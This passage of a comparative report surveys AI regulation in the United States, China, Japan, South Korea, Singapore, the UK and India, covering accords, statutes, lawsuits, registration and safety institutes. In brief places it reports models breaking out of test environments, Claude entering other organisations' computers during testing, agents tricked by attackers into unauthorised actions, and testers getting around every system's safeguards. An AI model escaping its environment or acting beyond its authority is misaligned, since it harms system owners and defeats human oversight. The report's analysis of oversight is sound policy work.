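The Accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The wording on the board committee is softer. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

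Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. In financial auditing, a public board sets the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. Frontier AI has no such board, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly asks who audits the auditors, though her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it.

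Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility. The Accord's text leaves room for later laws or regulations. The vice president, however, used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

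### The laws that bind companies

California already requires some of what the Accord asks for. Its Senate Bill 53 makes large frontier developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state does not dictate the framework's conclusions, but a company that fails to follow its published framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In effect, the law turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which suits the view that companies know more than legislators. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is much the same but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

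Colorado tried something closer to the European model. Its 2024 law covered high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to assess their systems' impact. Companies objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". The legislature delayed the law to June 2026. That April, xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law about telling people when automated tools affect important decisions.

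| State law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; assess impact | Never |
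| Colorado, 2026 replacement | Give notice; explain adverse decisions; offer correction of data and human review | From 1 January 2027 |

Suppose the cashier whom the hiring tool rejected in Lyon had applied in Denver instead. From January, she can expect an explanation and ask for a person to review her case. She has lost the rule that would have required the supermarket and the tool's developer to check for bias before she applied. Her other protection is ordinary discrimination law, which covers biased tools as well as biased managers. However, an April 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group. Biased hiring software often leads to such cases, so she would probably need her own lawyer.

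Derek Mobley's case shows how long that can take. In February 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging that it discriminated against him based on race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make the maker of a tool liable as well as its user. The judge did not let other applicants over 40 join the age claim until May 2025.

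Courts have also heard claims about chatbots. A Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement presumably helped the family, but it left no ruling on what a company owes a user who becomes attached to its product. If liability is to substitute for regulation, other companies need rulings to learn from, and wealthy defendants can often avoid those rulings by settling.

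In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit, asking a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. A court would have to interpret that law very broadly to halt an industry's research, and the suit seems unlikely to succeed in full.

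The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power over consumer AI of any federal body and can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

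This power could give the Accord some legal force. If a company falsely tells its customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The administration can also change the agency's priorities. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Action Plan.

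The FTC's chairman also helps to lead the task force that is putting the Accord into practice, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has told AI labs to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). So the same official negotiates voluntary commitments with Anthropic and OpenAI and oversees an investigation of them. This might make the companies take the commitments more seriously, or it might equally lead them to expect gentler treatment in return for cooperation.

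### Preemption and the new Congress

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace state rules expressly, by naming what states may not regulate. Courts can also find that federal law overrides a state rule when a company cannot obey both, when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal law leaves no room for state rules.

Each of these routes needs a federal law, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. The president's disapproval does not displace a state law, so the December 2025 order relies on lawsuits and funding. The Justice Department can argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court made such claims hard to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farmers were in other states. Claims that a law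 compels speech may have a better chance, since some state laws require companies to publish statements.

Congress could set minimum standards and let states add stricter rules, or set standards that states may not exceed. It could also forbid state rules without replacing them. In 2025, the House passed a version of this last option as a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

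Another such attempt is less likely to succeed after the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the publication Transformer, argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though AI does not seem to have decided many races. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A bargain is therefore more plausible than a victory for either side. Many Democrats want federal safety duties for frontier developers, and they could get them by accepting the limit on state duties that the industry wants.

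Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects both. These may be the first practical change, because the new committees will start work in the same month that the companies have to produce their standards, and a committee could ask to see them.

### Broken promises, differing laws and irreversible harm

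A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Even while a promise formally stands, companies may show little evidence that they are keeping it. Researchers scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown about their 2023 commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have had good security, but outsiders could not check, so they had little reason to rely on its promise.

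Defenders can fairly reply that the Accord is more specific than its predecessor, has dates, and involves a few companies that the government meets regularly. A missed deadline on 31 December would be easy to notice. California can also enforce the largest developers' published frameworks. These points answer the objection for companies that have made precise public promises, but much less well for internal standards that a company writes and can rewrite.

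Companies complain that they face fifty sets of rules, and the laws do differ. Texas prohibits developing AI with the intent to discriminate, and under its statute unequal results alone do not prove intent. Colorado's 2024 law would have covered unequal results as well. But a company that complied with Colorado's law would have had little trouble in Texas, and one that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline. These laws differ in strictness, and it is much harder to find cases where obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Tracking all the rules is a real cost for a small company that sells hiring software nationwide, but it is a weak reason to displace the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

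Irreversible harm is the hardest problem for this approach. If a developer is worth $100 billion and its AI model helps someone cause $500 billion of damage, the company can lose at most a fifth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only about a fifth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. If the harm is a pandemic, many of the people with a claim would be dead. The state laws do not solve this problem. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

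The best reply is that disasters usually follow smaller failures, and a country that notices them can act in time. The events of 2026 partly support this. Models broke out of test environments, companies disclosed it, and within months a national agreement covered unintended access to other systems. But this depended on the early failures being mild and on the companies reporting them. For risks that might arrive without a mild version first, some duty before release seems necessary, and the June order's voluntary month of access is the closest thing the federal government has to one.

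### AI as a service with a company behind it

In the American model, AI is a service people choose to use, like a bank or a phone plan. They can stop using it if they dislike it, and complain or sue if it harms them. As in the EU, the system has no rights or duties, and statutes in Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood.

This gives adults a good deal of freedom, including to use AI in ways that officials would find unwise. It suits the fifteen-year-old in Sacramento less well, which is partly why California has a separate law on companion chatbots. Her cousin in Reno has to rely more on the company's own policies and on any damages a court might award after she is harmed.

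The cashier in Denver did not choose the hiring tool and cannot switch to another. The organisations whose computers Claude entered during testing made no choice either, since they may not have been Anthropic's customers. As companies give AI agents more work on other people's systems, more of those affected will be in that position, and the right to take their business elsewhere will not protect them.

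## China: state direction, registration and control of content

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first submit it to the state for review. Officials check where the training data came from, how the model answers political questions and what the company does about illegal content. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party under a second name. A local government office may also be paying part of the company's computing bill.

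### The case for state direction

Chinese officials describe development and security as a single task. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, defends this view in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (translated by Cowhig, 2026). Zou warns that criminals' use of swapped faces and cloned voices for fraud undermines people's trust in what they see. A government that wants everyone to use AI therefore has good reason to deal with the fraud early. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China already had over 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months before.

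China can also point to its speed. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties for hiring tools still do not apply. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), calls the Chinese method "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking. Regulators deal with urgent problems first, one kind of service at a time. Zhi argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them would end up as vague principles. A narrow rule also does limited damage if it is bad, and an agency can rewrite it without going to the legislature.

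Officials expect the state to take responsibility for social effects that nobody in the market pays for. A video app earns more when people cannot stop watching, but the company does not pay when users lose sleep or a rumour spreads through a city overnight. Lawsuits are a poor remedy because few users lose enough to sue. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by China Daily, says AI safety policy should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

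### Rules for one kind of service at a time

The law firm Han Kun's guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces the sequence of rules from 2022. The table adds the amended Cybersecurity Law and the policy on AI agents.

| Instrument | What it covers | Main duties or aims | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | Feeds, search rankings, shopping suggestions | File influential algorithms; let users switch off personalisation; no unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits | March 2022 |
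| Deep synthesis provisions | Synthetic media, such as face swaps and generated voices | Label content that could confuse people; get separate consent to edit a face or voice | January 2023 |
| Generative AI measures | Chatbots and generators open to the public | Pass a security assessment; record data sources; correct illegal output | August 2023 |
| Labelling measures | AI services and the platforms that carry their content | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | September 2025 |
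| Amended Cybersecurity Law | AI in general | State support for research, with ethics norms and risk monitoring | January 2026 |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | AI research and development | Set up an ethics committee; send sensitive projects to outside experts | April 2026 |
| Opinions on AI agents | AI agents | Keep the final decision with the user; control agents according to risk | May 2026 |

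Each rule reuses parts of the earlier ones. The 2022 provisions created a public register of algorithms and required services to use it if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning roughly that they can influence or mobilise many people. Regulators then applied the same register and test to synthetic media and chatbots. This saves work, but it also means that rules shaped by a concern with political influence now cover products for writing emails and doing homework.

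The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the sequence. A spokesman for the legislature called its new AI article a provision of principle, according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and to strengthening supervision. It imposes no specific new duty on chatbot companies, but it gives later rules a basis in national law.

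Ethics review applies earlier in a system's life. The generative AI measures exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, whereas the ethics measures cover research at universities, hospitals and companies. Committees consider human wellbeing, fairness, control, transparency, responsibility and privacy. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, list the projects that also need a second review by outside experts:

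- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

A project can skip the second review if ethics was already a condition of another filing or approval. Smaller companies can use outside ethics centres instead of building their own expertise.

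AI agents raised a different problem because they act on other systems. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao mentions stolen credentials and agents that attackers tricked into unauthorised actions. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint opinions, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Developers are to separate decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and has the final say over it. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, they rely mostly on companies' self-assessment and platform rules.

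The opinions are policy guidance, and many of their sentences are instructions to officials to "study" or "explore" something. A draft law from Zhejiang University shows what firmer rules might look like. Under the draft, a user who asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants has not authorised it to order or pay, according to a news report that Cowhig translated in *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (2026). The agent could not widen its authority by reinterpreting the task or calling another tool.

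### One chatbot, from training data to inspection

A Shanghai company that trains its own model for a general chatbot has to begin by recording where the training text came from, whether it obtained the text lawfully and who owns the rights. It also needs the full assessment, whereas a company that only connects its app to another company's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office.

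A 2024 document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the numerical requirements for the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so to pass, a chatbot has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid politics altogether.

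The company sends the results to the Shanghai cyberspace office. Officials there review the file and can test the model themselves before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The process is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot safely launch without completing it. The CAC had listed 302 filed generative AI services by the end of 2024, which suggests that the process is demanding but that many services can pass it.

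The company separately files its algorithm in the 2022 register, describing what the algorithm does and assessing its risks. Before listing the chatbot, an app store checks whether it generates content and whether it has the required labels. A visible label tells users that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider and gives the item a number, so officials can trace a fake video back to the service that made it.

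If the company finds illegal output after launch, it must stop it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities. If a user tries to do something illegal with the chatbot, the company must restrict the service, keep records and report the attempt, so a private conversation can become evidence. If the chatbot offered continuing emotional interaction, it would fall under separate measures on human-like services, in force since July 2026.

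Inspectors can later ask for details of the training data, the rules for labelling it and the algorithm, and can order changes or suspend the service. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of this year's stricter enforcement to the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for violating these rules. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so even the largest companies cannot count on leniency.

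This process would be less useful to the cashier in the Lyon and Denver examples if she applied for a job in Shanghai, because the chatbot measures apply to services for the public and not to a supermarket's internal hiring tool. She would be protected by the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets her ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her and refuse one that a machine made alone. China's registration concentrates on services that can influence the public, while the EU's heaviest duties apply to tools that can affect a person's rights.

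### AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan and public money

The state also sets targets for how much people use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to put AI into research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The target is over 70% adoption of AI agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027, according to the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC presents its policy on agents as a way to carry out AI Plus.

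Ministries then turn the programme into plans for their own sectors. The *Implementation Opinions* (2026), from the industry ministry (MIIT) and several other bodies, do this for manufacturing. One of those bodies supervises the large state-owned companies, which makes it easier to find factories willing to try a new system. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), which runs to 2030, has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, and another on applying digital and intelligent technology throughout the economy. The next chapter is on a "healthy and orderly" environment for development, so promotion and regulation appear in the same part of the plan.

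Public money supports these plans. A national chip fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. The chatbot company could apply for these vouchers while the city's cyberspace office was examining its model.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this sense of a national mission helps adoption because institutions know what the government wants. Western doctors and teachers, by contrast, often use AI informally without knowing whether they are allowed to. The argument is plausible, although the evidence is thin, consisting of conversations with 25 professionals in three countries. However, an agency responsible for a 70% adoption target has a reason to be lenient with a product that would help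 meet it, and officials may count installations that nobody uses.

### Why there is no single AI law

China has been planning a comprehensive AI law for years. The State Council intended to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), but no law followed. The State Council's 2026 plan again calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation. The legislature's 2026 plan lists AI as a subject for research and drafting, with debate when circumstances allow. In November 2026 the planning agency said it would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A law is coming in some form, but these plans set no date for passing it.

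Zhi told Legal Daily that lawmakers first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the existing rules work. This is a sensible reason to wait, given that the EU had to postpone the high-risk duties in its AI Act. Waiting probably also suits the agencies, because they can change their own rules without a public debate in the legislature.

Chinese scholars acknowledge that most of the narrow rules have limited force because they are agency rules, which rank below statutes and can usually impose fines of no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A large company would hardly notice such a fine, so regulators rely on other laws or on the threat of suspension. Scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) want to move algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law. They also want clearer liability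 for developers, providers and users, and better remedies for people who are harmed.

Several groups of scholars have published draft AI laws. One from 2024 would require a licence only for activities on a "negative list" and let everything else proceed with registration. This would be lighter than the current system for many companies, and it would require the government to list the uses it considers dangerous.

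### Censorship, discretion and recourse

Critics object that this kind of security assessment is also political censorship, and the text of the rules supports their objection. Eight of the 31 risks in the TC260 document are listed as violations of "core socialist values". They include incitement to subversion as well as terrorism and pornography, and companies must comply with the rules on all of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, even as Chinese experts give more attention to other dangers.

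Chinese officials can reply that every government forbids some output. The EU bans sexual deepfakes, and the White House has barred federal agencies from buying models with "ideological biases". Most of the TC260 list would also be unremarkable in the EU, since it covers discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and unreliable answers. China's safety work also extends beyond speech. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had warned of loss of control over AI and of biological risks.

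This reply works for fraud and terrorism but not for politics. The American order limits what the government buys, while the Chinese rule applies to every chatbot open to the public, and the Party decides which criticism of itself counts as subversion. The US government's AI testing centre reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did. A rival government ran that test, so the exact ratio calls for some caution, but the rules would lead one to expect a difference in this direction. A chatbot that passes the Chinese assessment may therefore be less trustworthy about the massacre of 1989 than one that fails.

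Enforcement also depends heavily on officials' judgement. They decide whether a service can "mobilise" society, and the opinions on agents require behaviour in line with "mainstream societal values", a standard nobody can measure. The CAC enforces through periodic campaigns named Qinglang ("clear and bright"), so a practice that officials ignored can bring a penalty two months later. The University of Turku's account cites the scholar Wenlong Li, who finds labels such as "state-led" valuable but incomplete for China, the EU and the United States, partly because enforcement differs from the formal texts.

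Defenders see an advantage here, because officials can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict. The 2023 draft on generative AI would have required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, but the final text required only effective measures to improve it. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final measures on AI companions also softened several requirements. Officials evidently do listen to companies. But while a large company can call an official to ask what a phrase means, a start-up in a smaller city has to guess, and it sensibly censors more than the rule requires.

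People can sue companies over AI, and on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on such disputes, including those over face-swapping and cloned voices. The provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The more autonomous the system, the more care its developer and provider must take, and the standard is stricter for robots.

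Challenging the state is much harder. A company can contest a particular penalty in court, but Chinese courts work under Party leadership and do not hear suits against agency rules. Neither a company nor a user can therefore ask a judge to strike down the list of forbidden content. If a government body misuses personal data, the usual remedy is an order from a higher body or a data protection regulator.

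Supporters answer that the state acts for people who could never sue. A user can complain to the company or to a regulator without hiring a lawyer or spending years in court, as Derek Mobley has in the United States. Prosecutors can also bring cases in the public interest, including against agencies that neglect their duties. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a law on these suits on 6 November 2026. These options help someone cheated by an app, but they do much less for someone complaining about censorship, because the prosecutor belongs to the same state that ordered it.

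### AI as an instrument of national development

The Chinese government treats AI much as earlier governments treated railways and electricity, as something a country needs to become rich and strong. The Lowy Institute quotes the 2017 national plan for AI on raising productivity and "comprehensive national power". Companies build most of the systems and compete hard with one another, but the state sets the direction and expects to manage AI's influence on what people believe and how they live.

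People keep some authority over AI. Users have the final say over what their agents buy or send, and the rules treat AI systems as products and services supplied by providers. The state has wider authority and uses AI to exercise it. Geopolitechs notes that the opinions on agents cover their use in administrative approvals, courts and the guidance of public opinion.

For the fifteen-year-old in Shanghai, this means that officials have examined her chatbot before she opens it, and her parents do not have to wait for a lawsuit to get a dangerous feature removed. The chatbot will also avoid some of her questions about history. She cannot lawfully switch to a public service in China that lacks this restriction, because every competitor has to meet the same content rules.

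## Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and India: promotion, guidance and testing

Most governments cannot direct AI developers as China does, because the leading developers are in other countries. Private investors put $4.5 billion into AI in the United Kingdom in 2024 and $109.1 billion in the United States, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and India all want their people to use more AI, and much of the AI they use comes from abroad. The five have responded quite differently. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute with fines, while Singapore has no AI statute.

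### The case for governing without leading

A government can influence how AI affects people without owning the best model. Hospitals decide whether doctors may rely on a model, and banks decide how much money an agent may move. National law covers both, wherever the model comes from. Most of the economic gain from AI probably also comes from using it. Many countries that did not invent the electric motor grew richer by putting it in their factories.

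A guide with worked examples can help a small accounting firm that does not know how to "ensure appropriate oversight". Technical testing helps the government, which would otherwise have to rely on the seller's claims about what a model can do.

Supporters also point to speed. Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that about six months later the government had drafted a revision because new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised the risk of cyberattacks. The EU, by contrast, needed an amending law to change the AI Act's dates.

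### Japan: a friendly country for AI adds penalties

A Japanese government council drew up the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and based them on dignity, diversity and sustainability. In the society they describe, people use AI as a tool and decide for themselves how, without depending on it too much or letting it control their behaviour. The principles also call for education, so that people who struggle with technology can share the benefits. Because Japan's population is ageing and the country is short of workers, "human-centred" is an argument for using more AI as well as for making it safer.

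Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 takes a similar approach. In Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the government said the law was needed because Japan lags in developing and using AI and because many citizens are concerned about the technology. Its stated aim is to make Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

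Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), published in English by Japanese Law Translation, is short and mostly instructs the government. Article 7 requires companies that use AI to cooperate with official measures. Article 16 tells the government to analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to base its guidance on what it finds. The government can also publicly name companies that don't comply, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. More unusually, Article 8 asks citizens to deepen their understanding of AI and to cooperate with official measures too. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which mainly treats citizens as people to protect from a product, the Japanese Act treats them as participants who ought to learn about AI, though it gives them no new rights they can enforce in court.

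Japan sets out the detail of its AI governance in guidelines. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists separate guidelines for businesses, schools, hospitals, farms, local governments and weapons research. Ten ministries and five public bodies set up the institute in February 2024, and it publishes guides on evaluating AI systems and on attacking them to find weaknesses.

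Japan relied on voluntary cooperation alone for about eighteen months. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and AI operators would have to report serious incidents. The government would be able to issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed them.

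The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) describes the reasoning in an earlier outline from a Cabinet Office working group. The group rejected a law covering all AI risks and wanted duties only for providers whose models could play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapons attack. It also preferred "indirect" penalties, under which a company that neglected safety would be punished only if it then refused to report or to follow the government's instructions. The outline does not specify the size of the penalties or the level of capability that would trigger the duties, so it is too early to tell how strict the law will be.

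In July 2026 Japan's parliament made it easier to use personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

### South Korea: a broad statute with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes AI, including through support for data centres, training data and small companies. The rest imposes duties, which are heaviest for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions.

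Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documents and, where technically feasible, explain the main criteria behind the system's results. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations have further safety duties. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea whom officials can contact.

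South Korea's law resembles the EU's AI Act, but its enforcement is much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest could come in January 2027. A company can be fined for not telling users about the AI, not appointing the required representative or disobeying a corrective order. A provider that neglects human oversight therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. Japan's working group arrived at much the same idea.

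Start-ups complain that "high-impact" is vague. Civil society groups complain that the Act does little for people who are assessed by AI systems they do not use themselves, such as job applicants. The second complaint seems more serious, because a company can ask the ministry whether its product is high-impact, while an applicant may not know that an AI system was used.

### Singapore: voluntary frameworks and a state willing to act

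Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, according to the Straits Times article *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore’s twin-engine approach to AI regulation* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, has preferred to use existing laws and update them where they fall short. The misinformation laws, for example, already cover deepfakes.

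Singapore is willing to regulate, even though its guidance on AI is voluntary. *Governing Intelligence*, a scholarly account of the Singaporean approach, describes the country as pro-business and "tech optimistic", but with a strong tradition of regulating for public safety and a record of decisive action on crypto assets. Singaporean banks also have reason to follow voluntary advice on AI, because the central bank that issues it also licenses them.

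In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for AI agents, among the first from any government. It is organised around four tasks:

- Limit the risk in advance by choosing suitable uses and restricting which tools and data the agent can reach.
- Make particular people accountable, and require human approval at set checkpoints, especially before actions that are hard to undo.
- Test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards.
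- Tell users what the agent can do and train them to supervise it.

The framework also warns that people who approve an agent's actions all day may stop checking them. It is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Its advantage over a general duty of oversight is that it is specific enough for engineers to implement. For example, a company can limit an agent to a list of approved payees without waiting for a standards committee.

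### The United Kingdom: existing regulators and a public laboratory

The UK left AI to its existing regulators. A 2023 white paper set out five principles for them: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. The financial regulator applies these to banks, the medicines regulator to medical devices, and the Information Commissioner to personal data. If the cashier from the earlier examples applied for a job in Leeds, she would rely on equality and data protection law, neither of which was written for AI. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but once in government it delayed the legislation.

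The more original part of the British model is the AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and belongs to the technology ministry. It studies what frontier models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, whether people could lose control of them, and how well their safeguards resist attack. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and narrowed its remit towards security and crime. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so it would not examine the cashier's hiring tool.

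Developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards off, so that its staff can measure what the models can do. The staff report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to launch. By late 2025, the staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or delay or block its release. According to TIME, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025.

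Defenders of the British institute think its lack of power is part of why it works. A company may show more to a laboratory that gives technical help than to an inspector who can fine it, and the institute can hire researchers who would not want to work for a regulator. This is plausible, and other countries evidently want something similar. In December 2025 Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed in its *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートの機能強化に係る緊急提言* that the Japanese institute take the British one as its benchmark and test frontier models before release. But the cooperation lasts only as long as developers see a benefit in it, and they are likely to see the least benefit when they are late with a product and expect bad results.

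### India: rules built into public infrastructure

India's guidelines of November 2025 conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. They set out seven principles, one of which is to favour innovation over restraint. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* describes the approach as self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, with subsidised computing power for priority uses. It found that the planned AI Governance Group and India's AI Safety Institute were still being set up. Some rules are binding, including a requirement since February 2026 that platforms label synthetic content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

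India also has public digital infrastructure that companies build on, at a scale the other four countries lack. More than 1.3 billion people have an Aadhaar identity number, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) carries over 20 billion payments a month between customers of different banks and apps. A public translation service, Bhashini, covers the main Indian languages. Farmers can ask a government chatbot about income support by voice in their own language, which is especially useful for those who cannot read the form. The Takshashila Institution sees such applications as a way to deliver public services where the state has too few staff.

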